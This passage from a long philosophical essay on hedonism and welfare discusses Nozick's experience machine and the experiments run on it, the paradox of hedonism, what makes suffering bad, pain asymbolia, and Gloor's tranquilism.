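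Defenders of the argument answer that it would be a remarkable coincidence if a brain as complicated as a human's had simple values. There are far more complex sets of values than simple ones, just as there are far more ways for the air in a room to be spread out than to collect in one corner. It is reasonable to start by assuming that a creature's desires are complex, but the argument is weaker for the values people would hold after reflection. People who reflect often look for general principles that explain their particular judgements, which may lead them towards simpler values. Reflection may also lead different people to different values, depending on what they cared about at the start and how much they value simplicity.

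A hedonist could also accept that evolution gave us many desires and say that we ultimately care only about the pleasure of satisfying them. We can't determine from evolutionary theory whether this is true. We would have to find out whether people still want friendship, knowledge or success when getting them would make no difference to how they feel.

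## Do people value anything besides how their lives feel?

Friendship, knowledge and success usually affect how a life feels, so we can seldom tell from people's ordinary choices whether they want these things for their own sake or for the feelings they bring. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that supplies only the feelings. It stimulates a person's brain so that she thinks she is writing a great novel or making a friend, when she is actually floating in a tank. She can have any experiences she wants, and once inside she doesn't know they come from a machine.

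### Nozick's argument

Nozick tried to rule out irrelevant reasons for refusing to enter the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which friendly aliens provide the machines and everyone can use one, so nobody has to stay outside to help others. Users enter for life, whereas in the 1974 version they come out every two years. Some people object that coming out would be depressing, which has nothing to do with the value of reality. Nozick also wanted readers to compare the machine with an average life, since even someone who cares deeply about reality might prefer the machine to a life of torture.

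The argument against hedonism about welfare then runs as follows.

1. A life in the machine can feel as good as any real life, and much better than most.
2. If only the way a life feels makes it good for the person living it, an average person would be better off in the machine.
3. Most people would refuse to enter, even after setting aside practical worries and duties to others.
4. The best explanation of their refusal is that they care about more than how their lives feel.
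5. The best explanation of so many people caring about something more is that something more is good for them.
6. Therefore, the way a life feels is not all that makes it good for the person living it.

The argument claims only that the value of reality would explain the refusals better than anything else, so it weakens if another explanation does as well. It doesn't assume that whatever most people want must be good. Most people want to be rich, but someone who doesn't care about wealth need not be making a mistake. If the argument succeeds, it refutes every theory on which welfare depends only on a person's mental states, including theories that count experiences other than pleasure. For decades most philosophers thought it succeeded. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists 28 who treat it as a decisive refutation.

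### Is the satisfaction the aim?

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a smaller example in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock predicted that pills would soon reproduce the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him that such pills were probably possible but that he would never take one. When Stock answered that they would be far more fun than doing the science, Yudkowsky agreed that they might be but still refused.

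He doesn't think a discovery would matter if nobody enjoyed it. He says he wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a room where no one could see them. But he wants both the discovery and the joy, and the pill supplies only the joy.

People can foresee a result of their actions without acting for the sake of it. A woman looking for her lost dog knows that she will be relieved to find it. If relief were her aim, a pill that convinced her the dog was safe at home would do just as well, and she could stop looking. She would refuse the pill because she wants the dog back, and that desire explains her relief rather than the other way round. Similarly, the pleasure scientists feel when they discover something doesn't show that they were after pleasure all along, though a hedonist might say it does.

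Butler's objection to psychological hedonism is that the pleasure of getting what we want requires an earlier desire, which can't always have been a desire for pleasure. Some pleasures need no earlier desire, such as the smell of bread from a bakery we happen to pass. But a scientist's joy in discovery does seem to require that they wanted to find something out.

Hedonists need only claim that happiness is the only consequence of our decisions that we want for its own sake. Yudkowsky overstates this when he says that happiness would have to be the only consequence. His refusal to take the pill counts against the weaker claim too, provided he has identified his own motive correctly. But he might dislike the pill only because he finds it unpleasant *now* to picture himself celebrating a discovery he never made. The same doubt arises about people who reject Nozick's machine, and several philosophers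 have run experiments to find out why they refuse.

### Why people refuse the machine

Weijers gave Nozick's story to 79 first-year students in philosophy and marketing classes, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found a smaller majority, 71%, with a shorter version of the story.

Many of Weijers's students did not keep to the thought experiment's assumptions. Among those who refused the machine, 34% gave reasons that conflicted with the story, such as a worry that the machine might fail. Another 10% called the machine scary or unnatural, which he took as a sign of an overactive imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably objects that the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out.

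The reasons students gave suggest that distrust of the machine doesn't explain why most of them chose reality. If we exclude the roughly 22 students whose reasons conflicted with the story, about 44 of the remaining 57, or 77%, still chose reality. But people may not know their real reasons, and some biases don't show up in explanations.

One of these is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. Nozick's readers believe they already live in reality, so refusing the machine also means keeping their present lives. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's description, a stranger comes to your door, says that because of a mix-up you have spent your whole life in an experience machine, and asks whether you want to leave. De Brigard put three versions of the question to 72 American undergraduates, 24 for each version.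 Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% chose reality, compared with 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13%, but in that version returning to reality also meant being in prison. The other two versions are fairer comparisons with Nozick's story, and they suggest that reversing the status quo lowers support for reality by about 30 percentage points. This figure is rough because De Brigard never tested the original story, so the comparison is between different students in different experiments.

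De Brigard concluded that people want to keep the life they know, whether or not it is real. He defends the same view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding that people may be averse to risk and that some find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But they mostly meet other humans there, so their enjoyment doesn't show that they would be just as content with simulated friends.

The Monaco result is as awkward for hedonists as for Nozick. If half of the students turned down a life that was real and presumably more pleasant, they were not simply choosing the most pleasant life available. They may have had good reasons. Basil Smith objected in 2011 that anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses all their relationships. Someone who wouldn't exchange their family for a more entertaining one isn't obviously biased, and their attachment to their family is hard to describe as a concern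 for how their life feels.

Weijers tried to write a story that favoured neither side. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one or the other for good, and he won't remember choosing. Participants had to say what would be best for Boris, ignoring his family and everyone else. About 45% of the 77 students who read this version chose reality. In an earlier run with 124 students, about 40% did.

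In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers breaks down the 40-point drop from his result for Nozick's story. Rewriting the story to remove distractions accounts for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and dividing the stranger's past between the machine and reality for 12. On these figures, the status quo has an effect, but a smaller one than De Brigard's results suggest.

The same slides report a test of how much relationships matter. Weijers asked 140 people in the United States whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 58% said no. He asked another 101 people the same question, but in their scenario their family and friends had all entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again. Only 32% of them said no, although he had asked both groups to ignore the effects on their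 families.

Part of that 26-point drop may reflect a sense of duty, which has nothing to do with what is good for the person choosing. But it would be a mistake to attribute the whole drop to an irrelevant factor. Reality without family and friends would also be lonelier, and people who refuse improved copies of their friends because they want their actual friends have exactly the kind of concern Nozick had in mind.

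Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences, and the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. Someone who takes the pill still lives in the real world with real people, and the only change is that her feelings no longer fit her circumstances, so the experiment is closer to Yudkowsky's pill than to Nozick's machine. The result suggests that many people don't share Yudkowsky's reluctance to enjoy unearned feelings, though the tank and electrodes may also have put many people off the machine.

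Some philosophers think experts are better at following the rules of a thought experiment. Löhr (2019), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, found little sign of this. Among people who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of non-philosophers misread the thought experiment or ignored part of it. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son." Löhr also mentions an earlier finding that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it. Others have interpreted this as evidence of bias, but it may instead be modesty, since someone can want their own achievements to be real without assuming that a stranger does.

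Adding up these effects would not show how much of the refusal is bias, because status quo bias and attachment to others overlap. Leaving one's life usually means leaving the people in it. Removing both effects seems to be enough to turn a large majority for reality into a minority when the machine offers a much more pleasant life.

### Two lives that feel the same

Someone can choose the machine without being a hedonist. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that Weijers's Boris would enjoy himself far more in the machine. Participants might think that contact with reality is good for him but that so much extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland calls this view "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism". It would explain why De Brigard's students were so much more willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

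To test whether reality matters, we need to compare two equally pleasant lives. Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies happy, believing his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In one version he is right. In the other they have all been deceiving him for their own gain, and he never finds out. His experiences are the same either way, so a hedonist has to say he is equally well off. Most people think the deceived man has the worse life.

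Eden Lin replaces Nozick's choice with a similar comparison. In his case, described in *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018), two people have exactly the same experiences, but one is in a machine and has nobody who cares about him or depends on him. If the other person is better off, something besides experience must contribute to welfare. Nobody has to give up a familiar life or trust a new technology, so the usual biases should have little effect.

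Rowland tested the idea on 81 people recruited online. He changed Weijers's story so that Boris had enjoyed the machine and reality equally and would be just as happy in either. This time 73 people (90%) said it would be best for Boris to choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland didn't let participants say the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a serious flaw. He replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two answers. He also asked participants to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and most of the others said that reality matters in itself. These explanations largely answer the criticism.

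Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, raises a difficulty he calls the "Freebie Problem". Nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true. Even a committed hedonist should therefore choose a real life over an equally pleasant one in a machine, since they lose no pleasure and the real life might turn out to be better. Choosing the machine would be irrational, so it is unsurprising that hardly anyone does.

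This explains why a hedonist might give the same answer as everyone else. It doesn't explain why people judge that the deceived businessman has a worse life, because they aren't choosing anything and gain nothing by judging it worse. A free extra also wouldn't attract anyone who was sure it was worthless. The Freebie Problem does show that Rowland's 90% doesn't measure *how much* people value reality, since someone who would give up a minute's pleasure for it would give the same answer as someone who would give up half a lifetime's.

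Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that moral feelings distort our judgements about such cases. Someone who really writes novels and makes discoveries contributes to the world, unlike someone in a machine, so we admire the first life more and mistake our admiration for a judgement that the life is better for the person living it. Kagan's businessman may contribute just as much in both versions, but we might still be reacting to the cruelty of the people around him.

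A case without cruelty or lost contributions is a better test. Suppose two mathematicians each die believing they have proved a theorem, and nobody else ever reads either proof. One proof is correct and the other contains a mistake. It still seems that one mathematician got something she wanted and the other didn't, but the difference looks much smaller than in the businessman's case. Moral feelings probably explain part, but not all, of why the deceived life seems worse.

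### Choosing something other than happiness

Experience machines are far-fetched, so evidence about ordinary decisions is useful. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people which of two options they would choose and which would make them happier. For example, one job paid more and the other left more time for sleep.

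The two answers usually agreed, but they differed too often and too consistently for chance to be the explanation. After the economists accounted for predicted happiness, people's choices still depended on whether they expected an option to give them a sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status or a happier family.

These people apparently thought they would sometimes choose the less happy option, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone aims only at their own happiness. But the choices were hypothetical, and a person who considers her family may be thinking about what is good for them rather than for herself. A hedonist could add that a sense of purpose is itself a pleasant feeling, which people may overlook when asked what would make them "happier". The two answers also agreed often enough that, for most purposes, each is a good guide to the other.

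### Are truth and friendship proxies for pleasure?

Some hedonists claim that other goods are stand-ins for pleasure, which would explain why people seem to value truth and friendship for themselves. Honest friends are usually more enjoyable than false ones, and knowing the truth usually helps people make better decisions, so a person might come to prefer truth even in the rare case where it brings no pleasure.

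Matthew Silverstein defended a strong version of this idea in 2000, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. A more modest version is easier to believe. The thought of entering the machine is distressing, and people often avoid brief distress even when this means less pleasure later, as when they put off going to the dentist. Nozick tells his readers to ignore this distress, but they may not be able to.

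Whether the proxy claim can be tested depends on the version. If people want truth only as a means to pleasure, they should stop caring about it once they understand that it won't make anyone happier. Rowland's participants understood that the truth wouldn't make Boris happier and still preferred reality for him, so this version looks false.

The claim might instead be about habit. A woman who grew up poor may keep saving string long after she has become rich, because thrift served her well for so long. People might likewise keep wanting the truth even when they know it won't help. If so, the desire should fade in someone whom the truth makes miserable year after year. Psychologists could test this, although it would be hard to find people for whom truth had brought misery and no practical benefits. Explaining the desire as a habit also doesn't settle whether it is a mistake. The woman would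 probably agree that saving string is silly if a friend pointed it out, but most people who think carefully about the deceived businessman don't conclude that their concern for him is silly.

A third possibility is that people unconsciously pursue pleasure in every choice. No experiment could test this, because its defenders can always suppose another hidden pleasure, as they do for the soldier who dies for his comrades.

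Economists have at least designed a way to measure the value people place on facts that a person never experiences. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2023), a register of economics experiments, describes a study in which participants make decisions for someone called Alex. He will receive two books by Nobel-winning economists, containing either handwritten notes from the authors or fakes. He prefers the real notes, but he could never tell the difference by looking. Participants say how much of Alex's cash bonus, up to $50, they would give up to get him the real ones, both when he will learn which he received and when he won't. If they would give up money only when he will find out, they probably think he benefits only from what he believes. Because the real notes cost Alex money, the design also avoids the Freebie Problem.

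### The paradox of hedonism

People who think constantly about whether they are enjoying a party tend not to enjoy it. Butler made a similar observation in 1726, and Mill reported in his autobiography that asking himself whether he was happy made him stop being happy. Sidgwick used the term "paradox of hedonism" for the idea that someone who aims only at pleasure is likely to get less of it.

Pursuing pleasure directly can work well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism* gives the example of jumping into a pool on a hot day. It suggests that the pursuit backfires when people keep the goal of pleasure too constantly in mind, and that the most plausible explanation is incompetence. People often misjudge what will please them, and could in principle learn to do better.

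In *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, Dietz (2021) suggests that a person who wanted nothing but pleasure might be unable to get any, however intelligent and well informed she was. He develops Butler's idea that pleasure comes from satisfying desires. On this view, someone who enjoys hiking needs to want to hike, or to want something that hiking gives her, besides wanting to enjoy herself. A person who wanted only pleasure would have no such desire to satisfy. Caring about other people's pleasure would help only if they wanted something other than pleasure. In a group whose members all wanted nothing but pleasure for themselves and each other, nobody would have anything to be pleased about.

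Dietz turns this into an argument against the view that only pleasure is worth wanting for its own sake.

1. A rational person doesn't want something for its own sake if she believes that it isn't worth wanting for its own sake.
2. So a rational person who believes that only pleasure is worth wanting for its own sake will want nothing else for its own sake.
3. A rational person who wants only pleasure for its own sake will get much less of it.
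4. Other things being equal, we should reject a theory of value if rational people who accept it will largely fail to get what it says is good.
5. Therefore, other things being equal, we should reject hedonism.

The claim that such a person will get much less pleasure depends on Butler's account, which fits attitudinal theories better than felt-quality theories. If pleasure is simply a way of feeling, a warm bath could please someone who wanted only to feel good. Dietz points out that the argument also counts against some rivals of hedonism. If people wanted only to have their desires satisfied, they would again have no other desires to satisfy.

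The weakest step is the rule for rejecting theories, because believing something can have bad effects even if it is true. A patient who overestimates her chances of recovery may recover faster than one who knows the real odds, but her belief is still false. Hedonists can say that people should accept hedonism when they reflect on it but think about other things most of the time, much as a practised pianist plays better when she isn't watching her fingers. Buscicchi seems right to conclude that the paradox is a practical problem for people who want to be happy and doesn't count against hedonism as a theory of welfare.

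The paradox is better evidence about motivation than about value. If Butler is right about pleasure, anyone who has been pleased to get what they wanted must have wanted something besides pleasure, so psychological hedonism is false of them.

### What people value and what is valuable

The evidence makes it likely that most people care about more than how their lives feel, but it doesn't settle whether they are right to. If hedonism is true and people have become fairly good at being happy, they would care about their friends and their work for their own sakes, because of the paradox of hedonism. They would have the same desires if friendship and achievement were good in themselves and people had noticed. Evidence of these desires therefore does little to show which view is correct.

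This weakens the last step of Nozick's argument, from the fact that reality matters to people to the conclusion that it is good for them. The hedonist has a rival explanation of why it matters, and we can't tell from the experiments on Boris which explanation is right. But a rival explanation doesn't show that people are mistaken. The hedonist also needs a reason to trust our conviction that pleasure is good while explaining away our conviction that the deceived businessman has missed something, and the main arguments for treating the two differently are weak.

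The inference matters less to someone who thinks that what is good for a person depends on what she wants, at least after careful thought. On that view, Phoebe, the physicist who refused the machine in writing, is worse off inside it because she wants contact with her family and her work, whether or not reality has value independently of her desires. The same view implies that the minority who want to plug in, and would still want to after careful thought, would be better off in the machine. Many people who reject hedonism because of Nozick's story find that almost as hard to accept.

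## Is the badness of suffering more basic than the goodness of pleasure?

Many people would refuse a machine that filled their lives with unearned pleasures, but hardly anyone would deny that a machine that filled a person's life with agony would harm her, even if the torturers weren't real. So someone can think that pleasure is only a proxy and that suffering is bad for its own sake. Hedonists accept both that pleasure is good and that suffering is bad, but neither claim implies the other.

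Kagan writes in *Normative ethics* (1998) that the value of pleasure and the disvalue of pain both seem "virtually self-evident" to anyone experiencing them. How the two are related is less obvious. On a privation theory, everything bad for us is only the lack of something good. Mathison rejects such theories in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* (2018) with the example of a man who is walking to an ice cream stand when excruciating back pain stops him. He misses the pleasure of the ice cream, but the pain is plainly bad for him too. If suffering were only a lack of pleasure, an hour of torture would be no worse than an hour of dreamless sleep.

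### The argument from agony

Parfit thought that nobody could define the concept of a reason in words. He explained it through examples, such as the thought that we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony. We can turn this example into an argument that agony is bad for its own sake.

1. Anyone in agony has a reason to want it to stop.
2. She has this reason whatever her other aims are, and even if the agony will have no further effects.
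3. So the reason comes from the agony itself, not from anything it leads to.
4. Therefore, agony is bad for its own sake.

People sometimes seek out pain. Thomas Nagel observed that they may want it as a means to something else, or because of guilt or sexual masochism. But a runner who trains through cramps still has a reason to wish the cramps hurt less.

In *Hedonic Value* (1998), Rachels uses severe pain to answer nihilism, the view that nothing matters. Rachels thinks that a person in severe pain has evidence that her pain is bad, and that this evidence outweighs the case for nihilism. Nihilists can argue that physicists can describe the world without mentioning value, and that it is hard to see why anything made of rearranged dirt should matter when dirt doesn't. Nagel objects that if we accept as real only what the best causal theory of the world requires, we have assumed that there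 are no irreducible truths about reasons.

Carlsmith's objection to Hewitt applies here too, since a nihilist could say that the sufferer is aware only of how her pain feels. A desire theorist could accept that her reason doesn't depend on her *other* aims but say that it depends on her wanting the pain to stop, much as Street argues. Agony would then be bad for its own sake but not intrinsically bad in the strict sense.

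Rachels extends his argument from agony to pleasure partly by analogy. If intense suffering is bad, milder suffering should be bad too, though less so, and intense pleasure should be good. He also thinks that anyone enjoying a pleasure has some evidence that it is good, but he admits that the evidence is more obvious when the experience is intense. A critic could accept the argument for agony and reject the analogy. The badness of suffering may therefore be easier to know than the goodness of pleasure, although that wouldn't make it more important.

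### What makes an experience unpleasant?

Whether suffering is bad by its own nature depends partly on what makes an experience unpleasant, and Rachels compares four accounts.

On the damage account, an experience is unpleasant because it represents damage to the body. This is hard to believe of loneliness, boredom or sorrow. Even bodily pain doesn't always correspond to damage, since a gentle touch can cause some patients excruciating pain. Rachels also mentions that manufacturers make mouthwash taste nasty because customers associate the taste with something that is doing them good.

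On the motivation account, which Korsgaard defends, an experience is unpleasant because it inclines someone to fight it. The inclination has to come from the experience itself, since a priest may fight a sexual pleasure only because he thinks it sinful. This account explains why some pains are worse than others, because a worse pain produces a stronger urge to end it. But the urge and the unpleasantness don't always match. Sidgwick pointed out that tickling makes people struggle even though it is hardly painful. Severe embarrassment can make someone freeze, and some depressed people have almost no impulse to change their condition. A defender can say that something is masking the urge, as when a pinned wrestler has an itch he can't scratch, but she would then need evidence that a depressed person has the urge at all.

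On the dislike account, an experience is unpleasant because the person having it dislikes it simply as a feeling. Heathwood's view of unpleasant sensations is close to this. Rachels imagines telling a blindfolded man to expect a red-hot poker on his back, and then touching him with ice. The man cries out and intensely dislikes the sensation until the ice begins to melt, but Rachels thinks the experience isn't intensely unpleasant. This example is doubtful because the man is terrified, and terror is very unpleasant. A child who wants pity is a better case, since she may work herself up into really hating the feel of a small graze. Defenders could count only the dislike that the sensation itself causes. But moods and expectations affect nearly everything we dislike, so Rachels thinks this version would be very hard to test.

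Rachels prefers the intrinsic account, on which an experience is unpleasant because of what it is like in itself, so two experiences that feel exactly the same must be equally unpleasant. His first reason is that when you jam your finger, the hurt seems to be in the experience itself. His second is that the rival accounts leave more to explain. Everyone has to explain why certain physical states feel awful, but someone who thinks a sensation is neutral until we dislike it must also explain why adding dislike to something neutral produces something terrible.

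A defender of the dislike account might answer that our likes and dislikes often make things matter. Baseball cards, for instance, matter because people like having them. Rachels replies that having a worthless card is good for him only because it gives him pleasant experiences. Hedonists will agree, but he won't persuade anyone who thinks a collection can matter to its owner apart from the pleasure it brings.

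A version of the heterogeneity problem also arises for the intrinsic account. Korsgaard asks what nausea, migraine, menstrual cramps and pinpricks could have in common other than our urge to fight them. Rachels agrees that they share no feeling, but suggests that they are united by all being bad because of how they feel. A sceptic can then ask, as with Massin's definition of pleasure, whether any experiences are unpleasant in that sense.

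Another problem is that if unpleasantness is separate from our reactions to it, the two could combine in any way. A species might generally seek, avoid or ignore pleasant experiences, and might like, dislike or be indifferent to them. The same options apply to unpleasant experiences, which makes 3⁴ = 81 possible psychologies. Only ours is fully rational, and it would be remarkable luck that we dislike and avoid exactly the experiences that are bad. Natural selection doesn't explain this, because a species that found eating agonising and sought out agony would still feed itself.

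Rachels answers that the universe may contain creatures of all 81 kinds, or that it may make no sense to ask how probable our psychology was. The first answer assumes a lot, since it requires many creatures that seek out agony. The dislike account reduces the problem but still allows nine combinations of motives towards pleasant and unpleasant experiences. It is simpler to deny that an awful feeling and our aversion to it are completely separate. The case of Bob's miserable day also suggests that they are not.

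As with pleasure, the choice between these accounts affects what else could matter. If pain is bad because we dislike it, other things we dislike may be bad for us too, but if it is bad because of how it feels, only experiences can be bad in that way.

### Pain without distress

Parfit supported the dislike account by citing people who report that painkillers stop them minding their pain without seeming to change how it feels. Neurologists have described a more lasting condition called pain asymbolia, in which patients with brain damage seem to feel pain without minding it.

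Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda (1988), in *Asymbolia for pain*, studied six such patients. Five had lost brain tissue because of an interrupted blood supply, and one had a blood clot from an injury. They still had basic sensation, but they didn't pull away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and they reacted with too little emotion or none. Five didn't react to verbal threats either. The patients seemed unconcerned about all this and unable to learn to protect themselves. In every case the damage included the insula, a region folded beneath the brain's outer surface. *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* describes one explanation, in which damage to the back of the insula keeps the emotional part of pain from joining the sensory part, so the patient still recognises the pain but isn't bothered by it.

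Not everyone agrees that these patients feel pain. Only a handful of case reports exist, each covering a few people (Duval and Klein 2025, *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*). Trevor Griffith and Adrian Kind argue that the reports are too ambiguous to rely on. Two patients in a 1948 paper repeatedly said that a pinprick didn't hurt, even when it drew blood. Other patients had aphasia, a language impairment that makes their answers hard to interpret.

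Duval and Klein reply that some patients without aphasia do describe their experiences as pain, and that those who never do may have a different condition. They also compare pain to a biological species. Nearly all humans have kidneys, but a person without kidneys who survives on dialysis is still human. Similarly, pain may nearly always involve distress without requiring it.

The evidence for the insula explanation is weaker. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, tested a 55-year-old man known as Roger. A brain infection at 28 had destroyed 90% of his insula and nearly all of his anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala, two other regions that researchers associate with the distress of pain. On four days, he was asked to keep one hand in water at 0°C for as long as he could. He lasted 87 seconds on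 average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. He rated the pain's intensity on two trials and its unpleasantness on the other two, giving the maximum rating on three of the four trials and 8.7 out of 10 on the remaining one.

Roger's results show that a person can suffer intensely without these regions, but they don't rule out that someone could feel pain without suffering. Feinstein and colleagues add that nobody had replicated the 1988 finding, and that the damage in those six patients often extended beyond the insula.

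Surgeons have also cut into the anterior cingulate cortex to relieve chronic pain, and early reports described patients who still felt pain but were less distressed by it. Most of these studies were poorly controlled. In the only two that measured responses to painful heat or cold after the operation, patients rated the pain as more intense and unpleasant than before.

Such reports from patients on morphine are apparently common in emergency rooms. The evidence is largely anecdotal, and Duval and Klein point out that it comes from people who are very high on morphine. Rachels objects that morphine-like drugs obviously change a patient's whole state of mind, so a patient could easily fail to notice that the pain itself feels different. His father, after taking a similar painkiller, Demerol, thought a sharp pain had become a dull one that didn't hurt.

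Most people have experienced something milder. L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics* (1996), describes probing a loose tooth with his tongue and finding the sharp pang "quite delicious".

If these descriptions are even roughly right, the sensation of pain isn't always bad, and distress is what makes ordinary pain bad. The cases don't show whether distress is an attitude or a feeling. A defender of the dislike account will say that Sumner's pang is harmless because he doesn't dislike it, while Rachels can say that it is harmless because the experience as a whole doesn't feel unpleasant. A case would count against Rachels's theory only if two experiences felt exactly alike and just one of them was unpleasant, and a patient on morphine can't report that. But both sides can agree that grief and dread count as fully as a broken leg in judging how much somebody is suffering.

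### Tranquilism

If distress is what makes suffering bad, it is unclear whether a moment without distress could be improved. Gloor (2017) argues in *Tranquilism* that, in one important sense, it couldn't. In his view, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change, and the stronger her craving, the worse the moment is for her. A craving is a conscious need for something about the present experience to be different. It may be a wish for a cigarette or for a tight shoe to stop pinching, or, in extreme suffering, a wish for the whole experience to end at any cost.

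Hedonists place experiences on a scale from bad through neutral to good. The top of Gloor's scale is freedom from craving, and experiences that involve craving rank below it. Intense pleasure can reach the top because it fills our attention and removes every discomfort. Deep meditation and absorption in music can reach it too, and he thinks these moments are no worse than ecstasy. So on his view, pleasure matters only because it removes or prevents cravings. Gloor extends the theory to unconsciousness, which is also free of cravings, so he considers dreamless sleep as good as ecstasy.

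Gloor gives the example of someone lying half asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning. She learns that she can have the most intense pleasure of her life for two hours if she first walks through the cold for a minute. She will forget all of it afterwards. Gloor thinks it would be perfectly acceptable for her to stay in bed.

This seems right. But if she had to make the same walk to prevent two hours of agony, which she would also forget, staying in bed would be very foolish. Most people seem to think we have a more pressing reason to avoid suffering than to seek pleasure.

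A hedonist can explain part of this difference by saying that the worst human pains are more intense than the best human pleasures. Mathison argues that pain is worse than pleasure is good, even when the two are equally intense. On either view, pleasure may still have some value for its own sake, and staying in bed could be acceptable without being the best choice.

### Epicurus and negative utilitarianism

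Epicurus called pleasure the goal of life, but Gloor points out that he meant freedom from bodily pain and mental agitation, not positive enjoyment. Epicurus wrote that we need pleasure only when its absence pains us. He also argued that death is nothing to us, because we don't exist when it comes. Critics object that death deprives people of pleasures they would have had. This objection is serious if pleasure is good in itself, but it has much less force for a tranquilist, who thinks that being free of cravings is as good as any experience can be. So although philosophers usually call Epicurus a hedonist, his view of welfare is closer to tranquilism than to Bentham's.

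According to strict negative utilitarianism, we ought to minimise suffering and give no weight to creating happiness. Tranquilism is narrower, since it only compares experiences and allows that achievements or other goals may also matter. It doesn't imply that we should kill happy people to prevent a little suffering, because their wish to go on living may count against this. Gloor does accept that, in a sense, an empty world would be better than one with many happy beings and a few who suffer. Gloor (2016) writes in *The case for suffering-focused ethics* that most views that give priority to preventing suffering are also pluralistic, allowing that other things may matter.

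Tranquilism and negative utilitarianism both avoid a problem that Ajantaival (2023) raises in *Minimalist views of wellbeing* for theories that subtract the bad from the good. These theories only work if enough pleasure can make up for any amount of suffering, or at least for some. Many people believe that a good holiday can make up for a headache, but find it much harder to believe that any amount of pleasure can make up for torture.

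### Pleasures without a prior lack

Some pleasures seem welcome even though nothing was missing beforehand. Suppose a contented woman reading on a train looks up and sees a valley full of snow. She wasn't craving a view, but this one seems to make her journey better.

Gloor discusses a similar objection about food. Most people enjoy pizza more than potatoes, but someone absorbed in a plate of potatoes may not be thinking about pizza. Her meal is flawless from her own perspective. We rank it lower only when we compare the two meals from outside, and Gloor thinks the difference in pleasure is then as irrelevant as a difference in the amount of endorphins released.

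This comparison is unfair to pleasure. The woman on the train can't feel her endorphin level, but she can feel how delighted she is, so her delight is part of what the moment is like for her. A moment's being flawless also doesn't mean that no moment could be better, just as one of two essays without mistakes may be far more interesting than the other.

Another possible reply is that she did lack something. Gloor quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who suspects that states we report as neutral are often slightly bad, with traces of boredom or worry that we have learned to ignore. If so, the snow may have relieved a discomfort she had stopped noticing. Many train journeys may well involve such discomfort. But Gloor himself says that states entirely free of craving exist, so the objection can instead suppose that she was already in one and the snow had no discomfort to relieve.

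People value some experiences far more than contentment, such as holding a newborn child or reuniting with a lover after years apart. Gloor replies that much of the appeal of these experiences comes from what they mean in a person's life. If the lover and the years of separation were only false memories, the reunion would seem much less precious. The reply is plausible and fits the evidence that people care about more than how their lives feel. But it explains less well why a sudden view of snow is welcome, because that pleasure hardly depends on the rest of the person's life.

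Depression is also a difficulty, because some depressed people don't try to change anything, which suggests that they suffer without craving. Gloor answers that they have lost hope and drive but still urgently want to feel different, since otherwise we wouldn't call their state bad. This assumes what he needs to show. If every bad experience counts as a craving because it is bad, craving can't explain what makes it bad.

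Gloor thinks different people can reasonably adopt different goals, so he doesn't claim that valuing pleasure for its own sake is a mistake. Tranquilism is a coherent view that someone may find attractive, and it shows that suffering could be bad for its own sake while pleasure was only a means of relief. For those of us who don't find it attractive, the example of the woman on the train gives some reason to doubt that pleasure is only a means of relief.

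### Could a bad life have several ingredients?

Suffering may not be the only thing that is bad for a person in itself. Kagan (2014), in *An Introduction to Ill-Being*, complains that philosophers discuss what makes lives go well and assume an account of what makes them go badly will follow automatically. He uses knowledge to show that it doesn't. If knowledge is good for us in itself, the corresponding bad might be ignorance or false belief. A stone is ignorant of everything, which suggests that ignorance is only the absence of a good.

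Mathison thinks that knowledge has several counterparts, only some of which are bad in themselves. Autonomy has no counterpart, so a person who lacks it misses out on a good but suffers no further harm.

Kagan's deceived businessman can help test whether deception is bad in itself or only deprives him of something good. We can compare him with a man who has no family, knows it, and enjoys his life just as much. Neither man has a loving family, so if the deceived man is worse off, the deception must be bad in itself. Many people will think he is worse off, though some may be reacting to his family's cruelty. An ordinary false belief is much less troubling. Someone who dies believing that a distant river is ten miles longer than it is doesn't seem worse off than someone who never thought about the river.

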